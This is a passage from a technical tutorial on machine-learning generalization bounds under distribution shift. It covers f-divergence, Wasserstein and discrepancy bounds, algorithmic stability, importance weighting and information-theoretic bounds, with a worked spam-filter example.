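Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give one formula for all of them. If the loss lies between a and b, and f satisfies a condition on its curvature, then

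|L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| ≤ (b − a)·√(D_f(P‖Q)/(2f″(1)))

The second derivative f″(1) is 1 for the KL divergence in either direction, 2 for chi-squared, 1/2 for squared Hellinger and 1/4 for Jensen–Shannon.

The choice of divergence hardly matters for a small shift, because each of these divergences is then close to f″(1)/2 times the chi-squared divergence, and f″(1) cancels from the formula. If the probability of an outcome falls from 0.30 to 0.29, each measure gives a bound of about 0.011 on the change. The measures give different bounds for larger shifts, as two examples show.

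In the first example, the loss is the outcome itself, which is 1 with probability 0.3 under P and 0.1 under Q. The average loss falls by 0.20, which is also the total variation distance. The other limits follow from short calculations:

- H² = (√0.3 − √0.1)² + (√0.7 − √0.9)² = 0.066, so the limit is √0.066, or 0.26.
- D(P‖Q) = 0.3·ln 3 + 0.7·ln(7/9) = 0.154, so the limit is √(0.154/2), or 0.28.
- χ²(P‖Q) = 0.2²/0.1 + 0.2²/0.9 = 0.444, so the limit is √(0.444/4), or 0.33.

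The second example shows why the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose a tenth of the deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, and the rest follow P. The density of every training example under Q is 0.9 times its density under P, so D(P‖Q) = −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. D(Q‖P) is infinite because the new inputs have zero probability under P. If instead a tenth of the training inputs never occur in deployment, the two values swap. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

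The table gives the limits for a general loss and their values in these two examples, where the loss lies between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Limit on the shift gap | Condition on the loss | When the measure is infinite | Outcome falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | A tenth of inputs are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | √(2σ²·D(P‖Q)) | σ-sub-Gaussian under Q | P produces examples that Q never does, or has much heavier tails | 0.28 | 0.23 |
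| D(Q‖P) | √(2σ²·D(Q‖P)) | σ-sub-Gaussian under P | Q produces examples that P never does, or has much heavier tails | 0.24 | infinite |
| Total variation | (b − a)·TV(P,Q) | between a and b | never; at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein | L·W₁(P,Q) | L-Lipschitz in the example | the average distance is infinite | 0.20 | depends on the distance |
| Chi-squared | √(V·χ²(P‖Q)) | variance at most V under Q | as for D(P‖Q), and in some cases where D(P‖Q) is finite | 0.33 | 0.17 |
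| Squared Hellinger | (b − a)·√H²(P,Q) | between a and b | never; at most 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Jensen–Shannon | √(8σ²·JS(P,Q)) | σ-sub-Gaussian under the equal mixture | never; at most ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Only the Wasserstein distance accounts for distances between examples, and none of the measures accounts for which features the model uses. A bound can also be useless even when the measure is finite. A loss between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, but the Hellinger bound reaches 1 when H² is 1, and the Jensen–Shannon bound reaches 1 when JS is 0.5 nats.

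The chi-squared divergence becomes infinite most easily. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean and variances 2 and 1 respectively, D(P‖Q) is only 0.15 nats, but χ²(P‖Q) is infinite.

### Which limit is smallest

The order of the density-ratio measures changes between the two examples. Hellinger is smaller than KL in the first and larger in the second, while the reverse is true of chi-squared. Liu and colleagues find a similar pattern when they estimate the probability of an outcome by its sample average, with squared loss. If the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, their Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon bounds are smaller than their KL bound. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, their chi-squared bound is smaller. If the training probability is 0.6 and the deployment probability approaches zero, the KL and chi-squared bounds exceed 1, while the Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and total variation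 bounds do not.

Total variation gives the smallest bound in each case, and Liu and colleagues show that no f-divergence covered by their formula gives a smaller one. This is expected because these bounds depend on the loss only through its range, and total variation gives the exact worst case for that range.

A limit that uses more information can be smaller. The chi-squared limit comes from the identity

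L_P(w) − L_Q(w) = E_Q[(p/q − 1)·(ℓ(w,Z) − L_Q(w))]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(χ²(P‖Q)·V), where V is the variance of the loss under Q. The value of 0.33 in the first example came from setting V = 1/4, the largest variance possible for a loss between 0 and 1. The true variance under Q is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives √(0.444 × 0.09) = 0.20, the exact change.

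The company does not know the variance under Q, but it can swap P and Q in the identity. The limit then uses χ²(Q‖P) and the variance under P, which the company can estimate from held-out source mail. When the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25%, χ²(Q‖P) = 0.2²/0.05 + 0.2²/0.95, or 0.842. The filter's error rate under P is 3.4%, so the variance of its loss is 0.034 × 0.966, or 0.033. The limit is 0.166, which is tighter than the 0.2 from total variation because it uses the fact that the filter rarely makes mistakes on source mail. The true shift gap is 0.056.

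Total variation also gives no bound for an unbounded loss such as squared error. Liu and colleagues give an example where the model is again the average of normal data, the mean stays the same, and the variance rises from 1 in training (P) to 2 in deployment (Q). With unlimited training data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2, so the shift gap is 1. The variance of the loss under Q is 8, χ²(P‖Q) is 0.155, and D(P‖Q) is 0.097 nats. The chi-squared bound on the gap is 1.11, and the KL bound is 1.24.

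### The Jensen–Shannon bound

In *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Jose and Simeone (2020) wanted a bound that stays finite when P produces examples that Q never does and that applies to unbounded losses. They compare both distributions with a mixture, R = α₁P + (1 − α₁)Q. If α₁ is strictly between 0 and 1, R gives some probability to everything that either distribution can produce. D(P‖R) is then at most ln(1/α₁), and D(Q‖R) is at most ln(1/(1 − α₁)).

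A second parameter, α₂, weights the two divergences:

D_α = α₂·D(Q‖R) + (1 − α₂)·D(P‖R)

With both parameters equal to 1/2, this is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian when the example comes from R, and all the training data come from P, then

E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/n)·Σᵢ √((2σ²/(α₂(1 − α₂)))·(D_α + (1 − α₂)·I(W;Zᵢ)))

The proof splits the gap into two parts by adding and subtracting the expected loss under R. The first part compares Q with R. The second compares the training example with R and contributes the mutual information, as in the KL derivation. Adding the inequalities for the two parts and optimizing their shared free parameter gives the bound.

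With equal weights, each term is √(8σ²·JS(P,Q) + 4σ²·I(W;Zᵢ)). If there is no shift, this is √2 times the corresponding term in the bound of Bu, Zou and Veeravalli. The extra factor comes from making two comparisons instead of one. Setting α₁ = 0 makes R equal to Q, and letting α₂ approach 1 then recovers the KL bound.

Jose and Simeone illustrate the bound with numbers that can only be 0, 1 or 2. Under P, a number is 0 with probability 0.48 and 1 with probability 0.52. Under Q, it is 1 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. D(P‖Q) is infinite for every p because Q never produces 0, and D(Q‖P) is infinite unless p = 1 because P never produces 2. The model is again the sample average, and the loss is its squared distance to a new number. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so σ = 2.

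When p = 0.52 and the source sample grows without limit, the sample average approaches 0.52 and the true gap approaches 0.92. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.48·ln 2, or 0.33 nats, and the bound approaches 3.26. This bound is valid and non-vacuous, whereas neither KL divergence gives such a bound.

Total variation gives a tighter limit in this example. TV(P,Q) is 0.48 and the loss has a range of 4, so the limit is 4 × 0.48 = 1.92. Jose and Simeone report that their bound is tighter than the total variation bound of Wu and colleagues, but that comparison depends on a constant. In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues multiply the distance by twice the largest loss, which is 8 here and gives 3.84, although multiplying by the range is enough. For the sample average, the loss varies only between 0.23 and 2.19 over the three possible values, so the limit falls to 0.94, close to the true gap.

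The mixture is therefore most useful for unbounded losses, where total variation gives no limit. Its two free parameters also help when the company trains on both old and new data. Jose and Simeone consider a case with 30 examples, two thirds of them from P, and a weight of 0.3 on the source loss. They find the smallest bound near α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.2, rather than at the equal weights of the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence.

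### Combining transport with density ratios

Some shifts move examples slightly and also change their proportions. The Wasserstein distance handles the first change well and a density ratio handles the second, but either measure alone can be useless for the combination. Liu and colleagues combine them by inserting an intermediate distribution η between P and Q. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz and also σ-sub-Gaussian under Q, the simplest version is

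|L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| ≤ inf_η { L·W₁(P,η) + √(2σ²·D(η‖Q)) }

The proof splits the shift gap into two differences, L_Q(w) − L_η(w) and L_η(w) − L_P(w), which add up to the whole gap. The KL bound applies to the first and the Wasserstein bound to the second. Any η gives a valid bound, so the company can use a convenient η without finding the best one.

The sensor from earlier that adds 0.01 degrees might monitor a furnace. During training, 90% of readings are 20 degrees (the furnace is off) and 10% are 120 degrees (it is on). In deployment, the furnace runs twice as often, so 80% of readings are 20.01 degrees and 20% are 120.01 degrees. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 1 per degree.

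No reading occurs under both P and Q, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance is about 10, because a tenth of the readings have to move by 100 degrees. Suppose an intermediate distribution η has the new temperatures but the old proportions. Moving from P to η adds 0.01 to the limit. Moving from η to Q adds 0.135, because D(η‖Q) = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.037 nats. The combined limit is 0.145. Using total variation instead of KL divergence for the second step reduces it to 0.11.

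Choosing η = P removes the Wasserstein term and leaves the KL bound, while η = Q leaves only the Wasserstein bound. Liu and colleagues also allow any suitable f-divergence in place of KL, and replace W₁ with the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over a chosen set of functions. If that set contains every function with values between a and b, choosing η = Q gives the total variation bound.

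Their full theorem bounds the average target gap. It applies the same argument to the joint distribution of the model and a training example, so the result also includes the dependence term. In the pure Wasserstein case, it becomes

E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ L_Z·W₁(P,Q) + (L_W/n)·Σᵢ E[W₁(P_{W|Zᵢ}, P_W)]

L_Z and L_W limit how quickly the loss changes with the example and with the model, respectively. P_W is the distribution of the trained model, and P_{W|Zᵢ} is its distribution once training example i is known. The last term measures how far knowing one training example moves the model's distribution.

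If f grows faster than any linear function, as it does for KL, η cannot put mass in regions where Q has none, so transport has to move every source example that lies in those regions.

### The cost of many features

Suppose the data have 1,000 independent normal features with variance 1, and the mean of each moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. A change this small in a single feature would be hard to notice. Each feature contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so D(P‖Q) is 5 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the KL limit is √(5/2), or 1.58, which is vacuous because the expected loss can't change by more than 1.

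Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV(P,Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−D(P‖Q))). This bound never exceeds 1, and it is smaller than Pinsker's bound, √(D(P‖Q)/2), when the divergence is above about 1.6 nats. At 5 nats, however, it is 0.997, which is barely below the maximum possible total variation of 1.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation doesn't help either. Together, the 1,000 changes shift the distribution by √1,000 × 0.1 = 3.16 standard deviations in one direction, and the exact total variation distance is 0.89. The expected value of some loss between 0 and 1 does change by that much. The Wasserstein distance is 3.16, which is also too large to give a useful bound for a loss that can change by up to 1 per unit of distance.

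The KL divergence still has a practical advantage when there are many features. If the features are independent, the overall KL divergence is the sum of their separate divergences, whereas summing their total variation distances can give a very loose bound on the overall distance. With 100 such features, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, which limits the total variation distance to at most 0.5. The exact distance is 0.38, but summing the distances of the separate features gives 4.0. A company can therefore compute the KL divergence feature by feature and use it to limit the total variation distance.

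If the model ignores 997 of the 1,000 features, the company can lower the limit by comparing only the distributions of the quantities the loss depends on. If those quantities are the other three features, the KL divergence is 0.015 nats and the limit falls from 1.58 to 0.087.

The label is usually one of those quantities, so the company has to include it in the comparison. As in the altitude example, a change in features the model ignores can change how the label relates to the three features it uses.

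### Measures restricted to the model class

Total variation is the largest change in average value, from training to deployment data, of any function with values between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is the largest such change for any 1-Lipschitz function. A smaller set of functions gives a smaller measure of the shift, and the company only needs a set that contains the losses its models can produce.

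The discrepancy in the excess-risk bound of Wu and colleagues, sup_w |L_P(w) − L_Q(w)|, is a measure of this kind. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is at most the total variation distance. It compares the models' predictions with the true labels, so computing it requires labelled data from Q.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms*, compare the models with one another instead. Write w(x) for the prediction of model w on input x. Their discrepancy is

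disc₂(P,Q) = sup_{w,w′} |E_P[ℓ(w(X), w′(X))] − E_Q[ℓ(w(X), w′(X))]|

where the supremum runs over all pairs of models in the class. (The subscript here distinguishes it from the discrepancy of Wu and colleagues.) For classifiers with a loss of 0 or 1, disc₂ is the largest change in how often two models disagree. It depends only on the inputs.

The best-known bound with such a measure comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier w with a loss of 0 or 1,

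L_Q(w) ≤ L_P(w) + disc₂(P,Q) + λ

where λ = min_{w′} [L_P(w′) + L_Q(w′)] is the smallest joint error of any single model in the class. The paper writes the middle term as half of the "HΔH-divergence", which is 2·disc₂.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let w* be the model that attains the minimum. If w is wrong on a deployment example, either w* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so L_Q(w) is at most L_Q(w*) plus the probability under Q that they disagree. Replacing Q with P changes that probability by at most disc₂(P,Q). The models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement under P is at most L_P(w) + L_P(w*). The bound follows because L_P(w*) + L_Q(w*) = λ.

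The gain from the restriction depends on the class. In the 1,000-feature example, suppose each classifier applies a threshold to a single feature. Any two of these classifiers use at most two features between them, so the probability that they disagree can change by at most 0.056, compared with an unrestricted total variation distance of 0.89.

Now suppose the class contains every linear classifier on all 1,000 features. One classifier can split the inputs across the direction in which the means moved, and another can give every input the same label. The probability that these two disagree changes by 0.89 between training and deployment, so restricting the measure to this class doesn't help. A large neural network can divide its inputs in even more ways.

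A restricted measure is also easier to estimate, because the complexity of the model class limits how many samples the estimate needs. But the class has to contain the trained model, and the supremum over pairs of models can be hard to compute.

The other drawback is λ, which depends on labels from Q and so cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. In the newsletter example, the inputs do not change, so disc₂ is zero. But every filter that classifies the newsletter correctly under one distribution misclassifies it under the other, so the newsletter alone adds 0.03 to λ. A small class reduces disc₂ but can increase λ. If the best single-feature threshold has an error rate of 10% under both distributions, λ is 0.2, far more than the 0.056 change in disagreement.

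λ can be large even when nothing shifts. If P = Q and the best filter has an error rate of 3%, then disc₂ is zero but λ is 0.06. The bound then allows L_Q(w) to exceed L_P(w) by six percentage points, although the two are equal.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh reduce this problem by using the best model for each distribution separately. Let w_P be the best model for P and w_Q the best model for Q. For a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, which excludes squared error,

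L_Q(w) ≤ L_Q(w_Q) + E_P[ℓ(w(X), w_P(X))] + E_P[ℓ(w_P(X), w_Q(X))] + disc₂(P,Q)

Suppose the company trains the best filter for the source mail, so w = w_P and the second term is zero. This filter has an error rate of 3% under P, and the best filter for the new mail has an error rate of 3% under Q. The two filters disagree on 2% of source mail, and disc₂ is 0.05. This bound then limits the error rate on the new mail to 10%. With the same figures, λ is between 0.06 and 0.08, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives a limit between 14% and 16%. Both bounds require labels from Q or an assumption about them, because the company cannot otherwise know how well any filter in its class performs on the new mail.

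## Bounding how much the model depends on its training sample

The learning gap needs its own bound, in addition to the limit on the shift gap. If the company can't spare any labelled source mail for a held-out test, it has to derive this bound from properties of the training procedure. Some procedures weight the source data or use labelled target data, which also changes the shift term.

### Uniform stability

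The proof of the stability bound swaps a training example for a fresh one, and it works because both have the same distribution. A fresh example from Q doesn't meet that condition. Uniform stability does limit the change in loss at every point, including points that only Q produces, but the loss could still be much higher at those points than at points from P. The fresh example therefore has to come from P, and the bound needs a separate shift term. If L_Q(w) − L_P(w) ≤ Δ for every model w, a γ-stable algorithm satisfies

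E[L_Q(W)] ≤ E[L_S(W)] + γ + Δ

Adding Δ to Bousquet and Elisseeff's high-probability bound gives the version for a single trained model.

Regularization is one way to make an algorithm stable. Suppose the algorithm minimizes L_S(w) + λ‖w‖², where the loss is convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in w. Let w be the minimizer for the original sample, w′ the minimizer after one example has changed, and r the distance between them. Because of the regularizer, moving a distance r from a minimizer raises its objective by at least λr². Adding this inequality for the two objectives cancels every example they share and leaves 2λr² ≤ 2Lr/n. So r is at most L/(λn), and

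γ ≤ L²/(λn)

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, γ is at most 0.001. (Many papers write the regularizer as (λ/2)‖w‖², for which the same λ gives 0.002.) For a loss between 0 and 1, the single-model bound adds 0.26 at 95% confidence instead of 0.001. If the Spanish share of the mail grows from 5% to 25%, the total variation limit adds another 0.2 to either bound.

Changing λ doesn't affect a shift term that uses total variation or KL divergence, but it can affect one that uses the Wasserstein distance. If a linear filter's loss changes by at most 1 per unit of its score, the loss changes by at most ‖w‖ per unit of input. If the loss at w = 0 is 1, the minimizer has ‖w‖ ≤ √(1/λ), which is 3.2 for λ = 0.1 and 1 for λ = 1. With the Wasserstein distance, stronger regularization therefore lowers the limits on both gaps, though it usually raises the training loss.

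### Stochastic gradient descent

Most companies train models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its loss on a few randomly chosen examples. Because SGD is randomized, the definition of stability averages the change in loss over the algorithm's randomness. In *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023) review what is known about when SGD is stable.

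We can bound γ by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on samples that differ in one example. If each step uses one example, it has probability 1/n of using the one that differs, in which case the two models move at most 2ηL further apart, where η is the step size. For a smooth convex loss and small steps, the other steps don't increase the distance. After T steps, γ is therefore at most 2ηL²T/n. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 1 after 50 passes.

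The regularizer λ‖w‖² prevents this growth because it shrinks the distance between the two models by a factor of 1 − 2λη at each step. The bound is then L²/(λn) after any number of steps, the same as for the exact minimizer.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the early bounds grow with the number of steps unless the step size shrinks. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps for a class of non-convex losses, provided the algorithm adds noise at each step. Without noise, their bound for non-convex losses also stays finite as the number of steps grows, but as the sample size n grows, it approaches a positive number that depends on how far the loss is from convex.

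Zhu and colleagues measure stability by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of models that two neighbouring samples produce. In the Wasserstein bound of Liu and colleagues, the dependence term measures how far the model's distribution moves when one training example is known, so this stability measure can be used to bound it. If changing one example never moves the distribution by more than ω, the expected target gap is at most L_Z·W₁(P,Q) + L_W·ω.

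### Weighting the source data

The company can correct for the shift during training by weighting each source example by q(z)/p(z), the ratio of its densities under Q and P. If the weights are exact, the expected weighted training loss of any fixed model w equals L_Q(w). When the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25%, each Spanish message gets a weight of 5 and every other message about 0.79.

The swap argument now works without a shift term, because both examples come from P and only the weights depend on Q. The average difference between L_Q(W) and the weighted training loss is at most γ. But a heavily weighted example has more influence on the model, so if the largest weight is B, the limit on γ rises to BL²/(λn). For the Spanish mail, B = 5, so with L = λ = 1 and n = 10,000 the limit is 0.0005.

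If Spanish had made up only 0.1% of the source mail, each Spanish message would have a weight of 250 and the limit would be 0.025. About ten messages would then carry a quarter of the total weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the errors can become excessively large when selection bias is strong. If the source mail contained no Spanish at all, no weights could correct for the shift.

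In practice, the company has to estimate the weights. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, ask how much errors in the weights can harm the trained model. They call an algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights on its training sample causes only a small change in the model's loss at any point. Formally, let u and v be two sets of weights on the same sample, each summing to 1, and let W_u and W_v be the resulting models. The algorithm is stable with constant c if, for every z,

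|ℓ(W_u,z) − ℓ(W_v,z)| ≤ c·d(u,v)

where d is a distance between the two sets of weights, such as the l₁ distance Σᵢ|uᵢ − vᵢ|. Averaging over Q shows that L_Q(W_u) and L_Q(W_v) also differ by at most c·d(u,v).

For the regularized algorithm above, c is L²/(2λ) with the l₁ distance. The proof is the same as before, except that the weight differences replace the single changed example. Replacing one example moves a weight of 1/n from one point to another. Since this is an l₁ distance of 2/n, the result includes the ordinary stability bound L²/(λn) as a special case.

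Suppose the company estimates the new Spanish share as 20% when it is really 25%. The Spanish messages then receive 20% of the total weight instead of 25%, so the l₁ distance from the exact weights is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With L = 1, using the estimated weights instead of the exact ones changes the loss under Q by at most 0.05 if λ = 1, or 0.5 if λ = 0.1. Without weighting, the l₁ distance from the exact weights is 0.4, so the loss changes by at most 0.2 if λ = 1.

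These limits shrink as the training sample grows only if the estimated weights also improve. Cortes and colleagues prove another version that uses the l₂ distance and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. With 10,000 messages, that eigenvalue can reach 10,000. In this example, the l₂ limit is smaller if the eigenvalue is below about 1,900, which requires the inputs to vary in many directions.

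This result compares the trained model with the one that exact weights would have produced. To bound L_Q(W) itself, the company can treat the estimated weights as exact weights for a slightly wrong target distribution, in which 20% of the mail is Spanish. That distribution is 0.05 from Q in total variation distance. For a loss between 0 and 1, L_Q(W) therefore exceeds the weighted training loss on average by at most 0.05 plus the stability limit. The 0.05 doesn't depend on λ.

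### Adjusting a source model on a small target sample

Hypothesis transfer learning adjusts a finished source model using a small labelled sample from Q, without needing the source data. The adjusted model is w₀ + v, where w₀ is the source model. If the company chooses v to minimize the average loss on m target examples plus λ‖v‖², the earlier proof gives a stability of L²/(λm), which is 0.002 for L = λ = 1 and m = 500. There is no shift term because the company now compares L_Q(W) with the training loss on target data.

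The quality of the source model affects the training loss. Since v = 0 is always an option, the adjusted model's training loss is no higher than the source model's loss on the same sample, which has expected value L_Q(w₀). Therefore

E[L_Q(W)] ≤ L_Q(w₀) + L²/(λm)

On average, the adjustment can make the model worse by at most 0.002, even if P and Q have little in common. The guarantee is much weaker for a single run. If the loss is between 0 and 1, L_Q(W) could exceed the target training loss by up to 0.17 at 95% confidence.

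With squared error, a good source model also makes training more stable. Suppose the model predicts temperatures, the source model's errors on Q never exceed B degrees, and the company corrects them by adding a constant v to every prediction. With λ = 1, v is half the average error on the target sample. Replacing one of the m examples changes v by at most B/m and the squared error at any point by at most 3B²/m. With 100 examples, the limit on the change in squared error is 0.12 if B = 2 and 0.0075 if B = 0.5, so it falls by a factor of 16 when B falls by a factor of 4.

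Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013) study regression of this kind in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*. They use hypothesis stability, which limits the average change in loss rather than the largest. They show that the leave-one-out error, which tests each example on a model trained on the others, approaches the true error faster when the source model performs well on Q.

Aghbalou and Staerman derive similar stability rates for classification in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023). They show that the most popular losses satisfy their assumptions, and they use stability to bound the generalization gap and the excess risk.

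### Noisy gradient descent

For an information-theoretic bound, one way to limit the mutual information between the model and its sample is to add noise during training. Wu and colleagues analyse gradient descent with the update

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇L_S(W_{t−1}) + N_t

where N_t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the model's d dimensions. The gradient has length at most K. (σ refers only to the noise here, and the loss lies between 0 and 1.)

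The information that one step adds about the sample, written I(W_t;S | W_{t−1}), can be calculated from entropies. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is, and the information is the amount by which learning the sample reduces the entropy of W_t when the previous model is already known. If we know both the previous model and the sample, the gradient is fixed and only the noise is random, so the entropy is (d/2)·ln(2πeσ²). If we know only the previous model, the average squared length of the step is still at most η²K² + dσ². Among all distributions with that limit, a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction has the largest entropy, (d/2)·ln(2πe(η²K² + dσ²)/d). Subtracting gives

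I(W_t;S | W_{t−1}) ≤ (d/2)·ln(1 + η²K²/(dσ²))

By the chain rule, the mutual information between the final model and the sample is at most the sum of these limits over all steps. This holds even if the loss is not convex.

With d = 1,000, η = σ = 0.01 and K = 1, each step adds at most 0.4998 nats of mutual information, so 1,000 steps add at most about 500. With n = 50,000, the limit on the learning gap is √(500/(2 × 50,000)), or about 0.07. When the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25%, the KL divergence is 0.144 nats, and the limit on the target gap is √((500/50,000 + 0.144)/2), or about 0.278. Without the mutual information term, the limit would be 0.268.

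These settings require a lot of noise. The gradient part of each step has length at most 0.01, while the noise typically has length √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. Reducing σ to 0.001 raises the limit on the learning gap from 0.07 to 0.69. The limit also grows with training time, and with the original noise it reaches 1 after about 200,000 steps.

Most of the 0.07 comes from treating the whole gradient as unpredictable, even though one message contributes only 1/50,000 of it. Conditioning on all the other messages replaces K with K/n in the derivation. The information about any one message is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats after 1,000 steps, and the single-example bound of Bu, Zou and Veeravalli limits the learning gap to 0.0003. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

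A similar change helps when the company trains on both source and target data. Wu and colleagues use the same information limit for both parts of the sample, which makes the bound looser for the smaller part. If only 500 messages come from Q, a limit of 500 nats allows 1 nat per target message, and the square root for that part is 0.71. But if the target loss has weight α = 0.5, target messages determine only half the gradient, so conditioning on the source messages reduces the limit from 500 to 125 nats and the square root to 0.35.

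Liu and colleagues analyse a version that uses one example per step. For a loss between 0 and 1 whose gradient has length at most K, their bound on the expected target gap is

TV(P,Q) + (1/n)·Σᵢ E[min{½√Aᵢ, √(1 − e^(−Aᵢ/2))}]

where Aᵢ is the sum of η²K²/σ² over the steps that use example i. In one pass with η = σ and K = 1, every Aᵢ is 1 and the dependence term is 0.5, because a single example determines the whole gradient in its step. Making the noise ten times larger reduces the term to 0.05. After four passes with the original noise, ½√Aᵢ is 1 and the other expression is 0.93.

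### An exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm

For the Gibbs algorithm, Bu and colleagues replace the bound with an equality. The algorithm draws a model with density proportional to π(w)·exp(−k·L_α(w)), where π is a prior distribution and L_α is the weighted average of the losses on the target sample S_Q and the source sample S_P. A larger k makes models with low training loss more likely. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, then

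E[L_Q(W) − L_{S_Q}(W)] = I_SKL(W;S_Q | S_P)/(αk)

where L_{S_Q}(W) is the average loss on the target sample. The symmetrized information I_SKL compares two joint distributions of the model and the target sample: the actual one, and one in which the two are independent given the source sample. It is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

The prior, the normalizing constant and the source loss have the same average under both distributions, so they cancel in that sum. This leaves αk times the gap between the loss on an independent target sample and the loss on the training sample.

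Bu and colleagues apply the formula to estimating a mean with squared error. If the variance is 1 in each of d dimensions, the prior is nearly flat and every example has equal weight, the gap is 2d/(m + n) for m target and n source examples. In one dimension, 100 target examples alone give a gap of 0.02, and adding 900 source examples reduces it to 0.002.

The distance between the source and target means doesn't affect this gap. If the means are half a unit apart, the estimate is 0.45 away from the target mean on average, which adds about 0.20 to both the loss under Q and the training loss on target data, so the company can see the problem in the training loss. A small gap alone doesn't show that adding source data helped.

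They also analyse a two-stage method, which learns some parameters from source data, freezes them, and fits the rest to target data. The gap then depends only on the parameters fitted in the second stage. If 990 of 1,000 means come from the source data and the other 10 from 100 target examples, the gap is 2 × 10/100 = 0.2. Fitting all 1,000 to the target examples would give a gap of 20. The frozen means can still be wrong for Q, which again raises the target training loss.

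Without target data, the formula doesn't apply, but Wu and colleagues give a bound for a countable set of models and a loss between 0 and 1:

E[L_Q(W)] ≤ L_P(w_P) + (1/k)·ln(1/π(w_P)) + k/(4n) + √(D(P‖Q)/2)

Here w_P is the best model for P. With 10,000 messages and 1,000 filters of equal prior probability, the best k is about 526, and the two terms that contain k add up to 0.026. The divergence adds another 0.268 for the growing share of Spanish mail.

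### Why unseen twins need the same distribution

Conditional mutual information bounds start from an imagined sample of n pairs, all drawn independently from P. A fair coin Rᵢ decides which member of pair i goes into the training set, and the other becomes its unseen twin. The expected learning gap is then the average difference between the loss on the twins and the loss on the training examples. If the model were independent of the coin given the pair, this difference would average zero, because either member would be equally likely to be the training example. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap satisfies

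E[L_P(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ (1/n)·Σᵢ √(2·I(W;Rᵢ | pair i))

The information about one coin never exceeds ln 2, so this bound is always finite. It can still be vacuous, because it can be as large as √(2·ln 2), or about 1.18. If someone who sees the model and a pair can always identify the training example with 55% confidence, the information is 0.005 nats and the bound is 0.10. Liu and colleagues note that this bound is smaller than the one based on I(W;Zᵢ) only if the information about the coin is less than a quarter of I(W;Zᵢ).

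Bounding the target gap directly would require drawing the twins from Q and the training examples from P. If every message in the new year had a footer that no earlier message had, the footer would identify the twin in each pair, so the model could add no information about which message was in the training set. The conditional mutual information, and therefore the bound, would be zero even if the filter failed on all the new mail. Using the coin to choose between the two messages wouldn't help, because the company would then be training partly on mail from Q.

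Liu and colleagues avoid this by separating the shift gap first. They use total variation for the shift gap and draw both members of each pair from P to bound the learning gap:

E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ TV(P,Q) + (1/n)·Σᵢ √(2·I(W;Rᵢ | pair i))

They also extend the dependence term to other f-divergences, which can give a smaller bound for some algorithms. For one pass of the noisy algorithm with η = σ and K = 1, using squared Hellinger distance reduces it from 0.50 to 0.49.

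After this split, the company can use any conditional mutual information bound for the learning gap. Lu and colleagues discuss versions that replace the model W with its predictions or losses on the paired examples, which makes the information easier to estimate for a model with many parameters. Another version leaves one example out of a set of n + 1, so given that set, the calculation covers only n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2ⁿ. This bound can be looser.

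## Estimating the shift from data collected in the new conditions

The calculations so far assume that the company knows exactly how its mail will change. In practice, it has to use mail that arrives in the new year to estimate the shift. The guarantees it can give depend mainly on whether anyone labels that mail.

### Testing the filter on labelled mail

With labelled examples from Q, the simplest course is to test the finished filter without measuring the shift at all. The company labels m randomly chosen messages from the new year and keeps them out of training. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

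L_Q(w) ≤ (average test loss) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

For 300 messages and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.088. The limit holds for any P and any training method, whether the inputs, the labels or both have changed.

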